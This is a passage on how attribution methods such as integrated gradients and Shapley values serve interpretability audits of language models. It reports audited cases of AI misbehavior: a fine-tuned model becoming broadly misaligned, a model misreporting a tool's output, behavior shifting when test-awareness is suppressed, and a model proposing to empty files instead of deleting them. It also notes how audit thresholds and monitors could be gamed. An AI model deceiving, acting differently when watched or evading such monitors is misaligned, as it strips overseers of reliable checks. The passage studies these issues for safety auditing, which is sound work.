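| EAP-IG and relevance patching, on language model circuits | Relevance patching conserves credit between layers, EAP-IG does not | Relevance patching more specific for heads and blocks, EAP-IG for neurons |
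| Spectral Circuit Analysis and EAP-IG, on attention heads | EAP-IG is additive and scale invariant, the spectral method is neither | Spectral method equal or better |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an axiom. Conductance also differs from the simpler measures in following the activations along a path, and the spectral method uses 500 prompts per task to find patterns that a method working on one prompt at a time would miss. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues does not settle whether the axioms help either. In its original 2025 results, attribution methods located circuits well, but so did methods that train a mask to decide which connections to keep, without any axioms about credit.

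Most of these tests could not detect any benefit of completeness, because they use only the order of the components. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same positive number can make them complete without changing that order.

The result of a ranking test can also depend on how the researcher runs it. Suppose the output is 3(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + x₃, and all three components go from 0 to 1. Components 1 and 2 are redundant, and the output is 4. Integrated gradients gives credits of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so it ranks component 3 last. The ablation effects are 0, 0 and 1, which put component 3 first. A researcher can start with everything on and remove the top components, or start with everything off and restore them:

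| Test | Ranking by integrated gradients | Ranking by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost by removing the top 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output lost by removing the top 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Output gained by restoring the top 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output gained by restoring the top 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each ranking does better on two of the four tests. This matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues describe their recovery score once as restoring the top heads in a run on the altered prompt and once as corrupting them in a run on the original.

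A better test would be whether the credits predict the size of an effect, though the choice of effect would largely determine which method does best. If the researcher removes one component and leaves the rest alone, ablation effects are perfect predictors by definition. If the researcher removes components one at a time in random order, the Shapley value is the average damage each removal does. If the researcher gradually fades the whole layer to its baseline, integrated gradients gives the part of the change due to each component's own movement. For (x₁ + x₂)³, the first component's figures of 215, 170 and 180 are each correct for their respective experiments.

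## Which axioms does a safety audit need?

The axioms an audit needs depend on what the auditor plans to claim. An auditor needs completeness to say that a feature accounts for a third of a behavior, but has to give it up to say what would happen without the feature. Published audits have mostly used credit to choose where to look, which is less demanding than either claim.

### What auditors have done with credit

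The clearest published case comes from OpenAI. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also started to misbehave on unrelated topics. They collected 35 pairs of replies, each pair written by the model for the same prompt, with one reply misaligned and the other acceptable. They then gave every learned feature in a middle layer a score at each token of the prompt:

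δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here a is the layer's activations at that token, ā is their average over a large set of prompts, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on the reply. The minus sign makes the score positive when the feature makes the reply more likely. This is attribution patching with average activations as the baseline. They averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the scores for the acceptable reply from those for the misaligned one, averaged over the pairs, and kept the top 100 features from dictionaries that typically have two million.

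To check the list, they steered with each feature, either weakening it in the misaligned model or strengthening it in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the replies. They also tested the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by credit changed the model's behavior than those chosen by activation difference, and the average change was larger. They repeated the study with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, and the same feature ranked first. It activates on heated political argument, and strengthening it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

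Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case where assigning credit made a behavior look less sinister. The model sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic suspected a deliberate lie. An attribution graph pointed to two competing influences. Attention to the tool's result favored 492, while attention to an answer the model had worked out when it read the question favored 491, and the second influence was stronger.

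Anthropic concluded that the model was not trying to deceive when it inserted the correct answer. It also found that deception features fired after the model answered, which suggests that the model registered the mismatch at that point. The supporting evidence, such as simulated users replying "are you sure?", concerns this later stage. Suppressing the early "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reports 492 would test the graph directly.

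Much other audit work uses activations without computing credit. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, probes (small classifiers that read activations) ran on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. A Claude-based pipeline sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

Credits could support five kinds of claim, and each needs different axioms:

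| Use | Needs | Can drop | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing components to inspect | Dummy axiom, scale invariance | Exact completeness | Integrated gradients plus patching in both directions |
| Predicting the effect of a removal | A stated replacement value | Completeness | Ablation |
| Stating a share | Completeness, additivity, aggregation consistency | Demand monotonicity | Integrated gradients |
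| Comparing versions | Shared components, monotonicity across functions | Path independence | Integrated gradients, with activations alongside |
| Pass or fail | Demand monotonicity, stability under splitting, continuity | Exact completeness | Shapley-Shubik rule on fixed groups |

### Listing components to inspect

A safety audit that ranks components needs the dummy axiom, which keeps components with no effect off the list, and scale invariance, which keeps the order from depending on arbitrary units. It does not need exact completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the total being attributed.

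The expensive mistake is to omit a component that matters, since inspection will weed out the ones that don't. Removing components one at a time misses two detectors when either is enough, and restoring them one at a time misses two detectors when both are necessary. Using both tests still leaves gaps. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three detectors are on:

f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃

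Removing any one detector when all three are on changes nothing, and neither does restoring any one when all three are off, so both tests score every detector at zero. Integrated gradients and the Shapley-Shubik rule give each detector 1/3, because the detectors are interchangeable and the credits must add up to 1. A complete method cannot give every component zero when the output has changed, which is a good reason for an audit to include one.

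A complete method isn't enough by itself either, because a component's positive and negative effects can cancel. An auditor should inspect a component if any of the three scores is large. For millions of features, attribution patching from each end approximates the two patching tests with little compute.

Splitting a feature pushes its parts down the ranking under integrated gradients. The formula that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used measures how far the activations extend along each direction separately, so if a dictionary contains two near-copies of a direction, each gets almost the full score and both stay near the top. But this formula double counts. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, both activations go from 0 to 1, and the dictionary contains the two axes and the diagonal between them. If we score the output instead of the loss, the scores are 1, 1 and 2. Each score correctly gives the effect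 of removing its direction, but together they add up to 4 while the output rises by only 2, so they cannot be shares of that rise.

The sign of a score is also easy to misread, because a feature that suppresses the behavior gets a positive score when it fires less than usual. Strengthening that feature would make the behavior rarer.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

The best way for an auditor to find out what a model would do without a component is to remove it and run the model. As earlier examples showed, removal effects need not add up to the total change in output, even when they are correct. The auditor has to say what replaces the component, since replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another prompt can have different effects. A claim about several components requires removing them together.

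Credit makes this affordable. Ablating two million features takes two million runs for each reply, while ablating a shortlist of 100 takes 100.

Steering can add a feature on prompts where it was inactive, so it shows that the feature can produce the behavior, not that it did. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction with two scores. The gradient alone finds features that could cause a reply, while the gradient times the change in activation estimates which features did cause it. Weakening a feature in the misaligned model is closer to removing it than their other steering test is.

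Any disturbance may change a model's behavior, so these experiments need controls. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, it also suppressed directions built from neutral pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing one of the four test-related directions moderately increased misbehavior in automated audits. Suppressing the other three or the neutral ones had much smaller effects. An ablation study can include a similar control by removing random features of similar size.

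### Stating a component's share

A safety audit needs completeness because a share must be a share of a fixed total. Additivity lets an auditor combine shares over prompts, and aggregation consistency keeps a concept's total from depending on the size of the dictionary. The components must also carry everything that reaches the output. Integrated gradients over a whole layer, with the dictionary's error as one more component, meets all these conditions.

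*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues that completeness is the only classical axiom that matters for explanations, because it ties the credits to the quantity under study. The paper also treats the rule for dividing the total as less important than how a component's absence is defined. It is right about completeness when the claim is about a component's share. But the division rule can matter a great deal when components interact strongly. In the earlier example of a model choosing between two answers, a component's share of the change in probability was either 96% or 4%, depending only on which component moved first.

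Negative credits make percentages misleading. With credits of 9, 6 and −5, the total is 10, and the first two components account for 90% and 60% of it. An auditor could instead say that the first component has 60% of the positive credit, but that figure changes if a dictionary splits a component into parts with opposite signs. Giving the credits themselves next to the total is safer.

Averaging a feature's share of the output change across prompts can also mislead, because it gives equal weight to prompts on which the output barely changes. Suppose a feature has a credit of 1 on a prompt where the output changes by 2, and a credit of 0.1 on another where it changes by 0.1. The feature's average share is 75%, but its share of the combined change is 1.1/2.1, or 52%. Additivity supports the 52% figure, because a feature's credit for a sum of outputs is the sum of its credits for each output.

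### Comparing versions of a model

Two versions of a model are comparable only if their components are the same. Anthropic trained a dictionary of features on one training snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked that it reproduced the activations of other snapshots about as well. Anthropic then looked for the features whose activations rose or fell the most during training. Over training, features for fictional AIs came to fire less on tests designed to elicit misbehavior, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy came to fire more on tests of honesty.

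Decreases in a feature's strength can matter as much as increases. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that weakened most when a model learned to give bad advice. Several represented a helpful assistant, and experiments linked them causally to good behavior. An auditor who ignored the sign of each change or listed only the increases could miss the loss of a safeguard.

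A feature's credit can change between versions because the feature fires differently or because later layers respond to it differently. Comparing activations shows only the first kind of change. To separate the two, an auditor can run the old activations through the new version's later layers, and the new activations through the old version's. Suppose the output is a feature's activation times a weight. Between versions, the activation rises from 2 to 3 and the weight falls from 5 to 4, so the credit rises from 10 to 12. If the weight changes first, the credit falls by 2 and then rises by 4. If the activation changes first, the credit rises by 5 and then falls by 3. Averaged over the two orders, stronger firing adds 4.5 and weaker use removes 2.5, which is more informative than the net rise of 2 alone.

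Changes in the later layers and changes in activation call for different axioms. If the later layers become less sensitive to a feature everywhere, its credit for the same activations should not rise. Integrated gradients guarantees this, as Young's result on producer incentives would suggest. The axiom for a change in activation alone is demand monotonicity. Integrated gradients can violate it, so an auditor who uses the method for such changes should report the activations and outputs next to the credits. The auditor also needs one fixed baseline for the changes in credit to add up across three or more versions.

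### Applying a pass or fail threshold

Aggregation consistency keeps the total credit the same when a feature is split, so each part gets less. Suppose a feature has credit C and a larger dictionary replaces it with k equal parts that matter only through their sum, so that each part gets C/k. If a network fails the audit when any feature's credit exceeds T, this feature no longer causes a failure once k reaches C/T. With a credit of 180 and a limit of 50, four parts of 45 are enough. A large enough dictionary would let any such feature pass, even though the network has not changed.

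The limit should therefore apply to groups of features. Someone has to define the groups, for example by the text that the features fire on, before computing the credits. Otherwise a developer could lower a group's credit from 180 to 130 by adding a feature with a credit of −50.

An audit that applies a threshold to credit also needs demand monotonicity. In the earlier example, the deception feature's credit fell from 0.25 on the first prompt to 0.09 on the second, where it fired more strongly. With a threshold of 0.1, the network would fail the audit on the first prompt and pass on the second.

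By Friedman and Moulin's theorem, demand monotonicity conflicts with protection against every kind of splitting, but an auditor doesn't need that much protection. If the groups are fixed, the Shapley-Shubik rule can treat each group as one player and switch all its features on together:

- Splitting a feature inside a group changes nothing, because the whole group still moves at once. For (x₁ + x₂)³, the first component's group keeps its credit of 170 whether it contains one feature or five.
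- Raising a feature's activation never lowers its group's credit if the output never decreases in that feature. The rise affects only the runs in which the group is on.
- The credits have no sudden jumps at kinks, because they depend only on the network's outputs, which change continuously.

With ten groups, the exact calculation takes 1,024 runs per prompt. The result holds only for that grouping, since moving a feature from one group to another can change the other groups' credits.

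Published monitoring uses thresholds to choose which transcripts to read, which is less demanding than certifying that a model is safe. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the techniques in an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Anthropic flagged training transcripts in which a feature's activation reached its 99th percentile. One such feature, for guilt and shame, fired as the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A threshold of this kind cannot certify safety, because about 1% of the reference transcripts will exceed it however safe the model is.

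Anthropic reports that it never used its probe scores for the Mythos 5 model as a direct training signal. The same caution applies to credits, because different functions can have the same credits. Training a model to keep its credits within a limit could therefore produce one that meets the limit without behaving any better.

### Axioms that protect people who pay

Some cost sharing axioms exist because customers pay bills and can respond to them. Under demand monotonicity, nobody can pay less by ordering more. The upper bound protects a small user from the costs that heavy users cause. Resistance to splitting stops customers from saving money by opening several accounts. Even completeness began as a budget rule, because a telephone company has to recover what it spends.

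Model components don't pay bills or make choices, but a researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and so can split one component into several. Stability under splitting is therefore at least as useful in an audit as it was in telephone pricing. Completeness is useful when the auditor states a component's share of a behavior, because the shares must add up to the whole. It is also useful when the audit has to list at least one component, because attributions that sum to a nonzero total can't all be zero.

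Demand monotonicity has a second justification when people read credit as a measure of severity, as they do with thresholds and often when comparing versions. A developer whose model faces a limit on credit has the same kind of incentive as a customer in cost sharing. The case for the axiom is much weaker when credit is read as a share of the output, because a feature can fire more strongly and still account for less of the output if the extra activation adds little and another component has become the bottleneck.

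The upper bound has no such second use. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, it would limit the second component's credit to 8, although removing that component lowers the output by 91. The bound would therefore understate the effect of a weak component that greatly amplifies a strong one, which is the kind of component an auditor hopes to find.

### When no single number is right

As shown earlier, each component's credit for x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1) can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the monotone path. An auditor can report that range. Every rule covered by the repaired version of Friedman's theorem gives a credit within the range, so a statement that holds over the whole range holds for all of those rules.

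Sometimes the range of possible credits is enough to rank the components. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with values 5 and 1, the first component's credit lies between 125 and 215 and the second's between 1 and 91. Every rule of this kind therefore ranks the first component higher and gives it at least about 58% of the output.

The ends of the range are easy to compute when components always reinforce one another, meaning that moving one component towards its actual value never reduces the effect of moving another. A component then gets the least credit when it moves first, which equals the effect of restoring it alone, and the most when it moves last, which equals the effect of removing it alone. If components always substitute for one another, a component gets the most credit when it moves first and the least when it moves last.

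In other networks, tests that switch whole components on or off can miss most of the range of possible credits. For example, the function x₁x₂(x₁ − x₂) is zero whenever each component is fully on or fully off, so switching the components on one at a time gives both a credit of 0 in either order. Integrated gradients gives them 1/3 and −1/3. Over all monotone paths, the first component's credit ranges from 0 to 1/3.

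Another option is to leave the shared part undivided. For two components, the interaction term is

f(both on) − f(only 1 on) − f(only 2 on) + f(both off)

For x₁x₂, each component's separate effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. For (x₁ + x₂)³, the separate effects are 125 and 1 and the interaction is 90. The Shapley-Shubik rule divides the 90 equally, while integrated gradients gives 55 to the first component and 35 to the second. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) derives a series of divisions between these two by cutting each component's movement into smaller and smaller steps. On a dataset of loan applicants, accounting for the route this way changed the feature ranking in 12.3% of cases.

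Interaction terms describe every on-off combination exactly, which credits cannot do, but their values depend on the starting state. For example, if either of two components is enough to raise the output to 1, then measuring gains from the baseline, with both off, gives each component an effect of 1 and an interaction of −1. Measuring losses from the actual state, with both on, gives each an effect of 0 and an interaction of 1. The second description suits an auditor who is considering removing a component. Ten components have 45 pairs, and 56 runs are enough to measure all the separate effects and pairwise interactions. Including the terms for larger groups, there are 1,023 in total.

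Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend two wider families of rules. The Weber set consists of the random-order rules described earlier. The Harsanyi set contains every way of dividing each interaction term among the components in it. Under a single order of arrival, each interaction term goes to whichever of its components arrives last, so the Harsanyi set includes the Weber set.

The larger family also includes rules that can give a component negative credit even when increasing it never lowers the output. For example, the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃ is non-decreasing in each component when all of them lie between 0 and 1. Its interaction terms are +1 for components 1 and 2, +1 for components 1 and 3, and −1 for all three. A Harsanyi rule may give the first of these to component 1 and the last to component 2, so component 2 gets a credit of −1. Non-decreasing positivity excludes such rules,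 and every member of the Weber set satisfies this axiom.

Il Idrissi and colleagues see these families as a way to design rules for specific purposes, such as allowing only orders that fit a known causal structure. In an audit, the Weber set is probably more useful for checking how much the results depend on the choice of rule. An auditor who chooses the probabilities after seeing the results can often get the attribution they want.

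### A minimal reporting statement

The checklist from Sarpong and Commey has ten items, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. They exclude research on circuits inside networks, because it does not usually produce a score for each feature. Credits for learned features do produce such scores, so the items carry over. Four of them are the minimum that another researcher would need to recompute a credit:

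| Item | What to state | In the audit by Dupre la Tour and Mossing |
|---|---|---|
| Output measure | The number explained, the prompts, and how the results were combined | Loss on the unwanted reply compared with loss on the acceptable one, averaged over 35 or 148 pairs |
| Component set | Layer, dictionary, groups, treatment of errors and signs | Projections of a middle layer's activations onto the features' directions, averaged over the prompt's tokens |
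| Baseline | The reference activations and where they come from | Average activations over a large set of prompts |
| Path | The route and the number of steps | None, since the gradient is taken at the actual activations |

The other items cover the axioms the method satisfies, the size of the computing errors, tests of the credits, and known weaknesses. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give a similar short list for methods that remove features. They define such a method by three choices: the behavior to explain, how the function is split into pieces when features are missing, and the weights that combine the pieces.

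The baseline deserves the most detail. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline changed the sign of most features' credits, for the same model and input. They count this as a failure only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the credits as the only correct ones.

A baseline can also undermine an axiom that the method seems to satisfy. In an example from Il Idrissi and colleagues, a model outputs X₁ + X₂ and ignores a third variable that is correlated with X₁. They use the Shapley value to divide the output's variance, estimating absent variables from those present. If the correlation is 0.8, X₁ gets 34% of the variance, X₂ gets 50%, and the ignored variable gets 16%. The dummy axiom still holds for the game that the Shapley value divides, but not for the model. With fixed reference values instead of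 estimates, the ignored variable would get nothing.

A fifth number, the total change in output minus the sum of the credits, takes little extra work to report. Fanale separates this gap into numerical error, which shrinks as the number of steps or samples grows, and a structural shortfall, which remains. In some networks, for instance, Fanale's own method gives an interaction among three components only a third of its true value, however many samples the researcher takes. Reporting the gap at two step counts shows which kind it is. Sarpong and Commey make a similar comparison in one of their sample reports, where the results at 200 and 2,000 steps differ by less than 1%.

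These details also help when two audits of the same network disagree. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output with the same components, then comparing the baselines and measuring the computing error in each. If all of these match and the credits still differ, the auditors have divided the same change in different ways. The range and the interaction terms show how much the credits can vary with the method of division.
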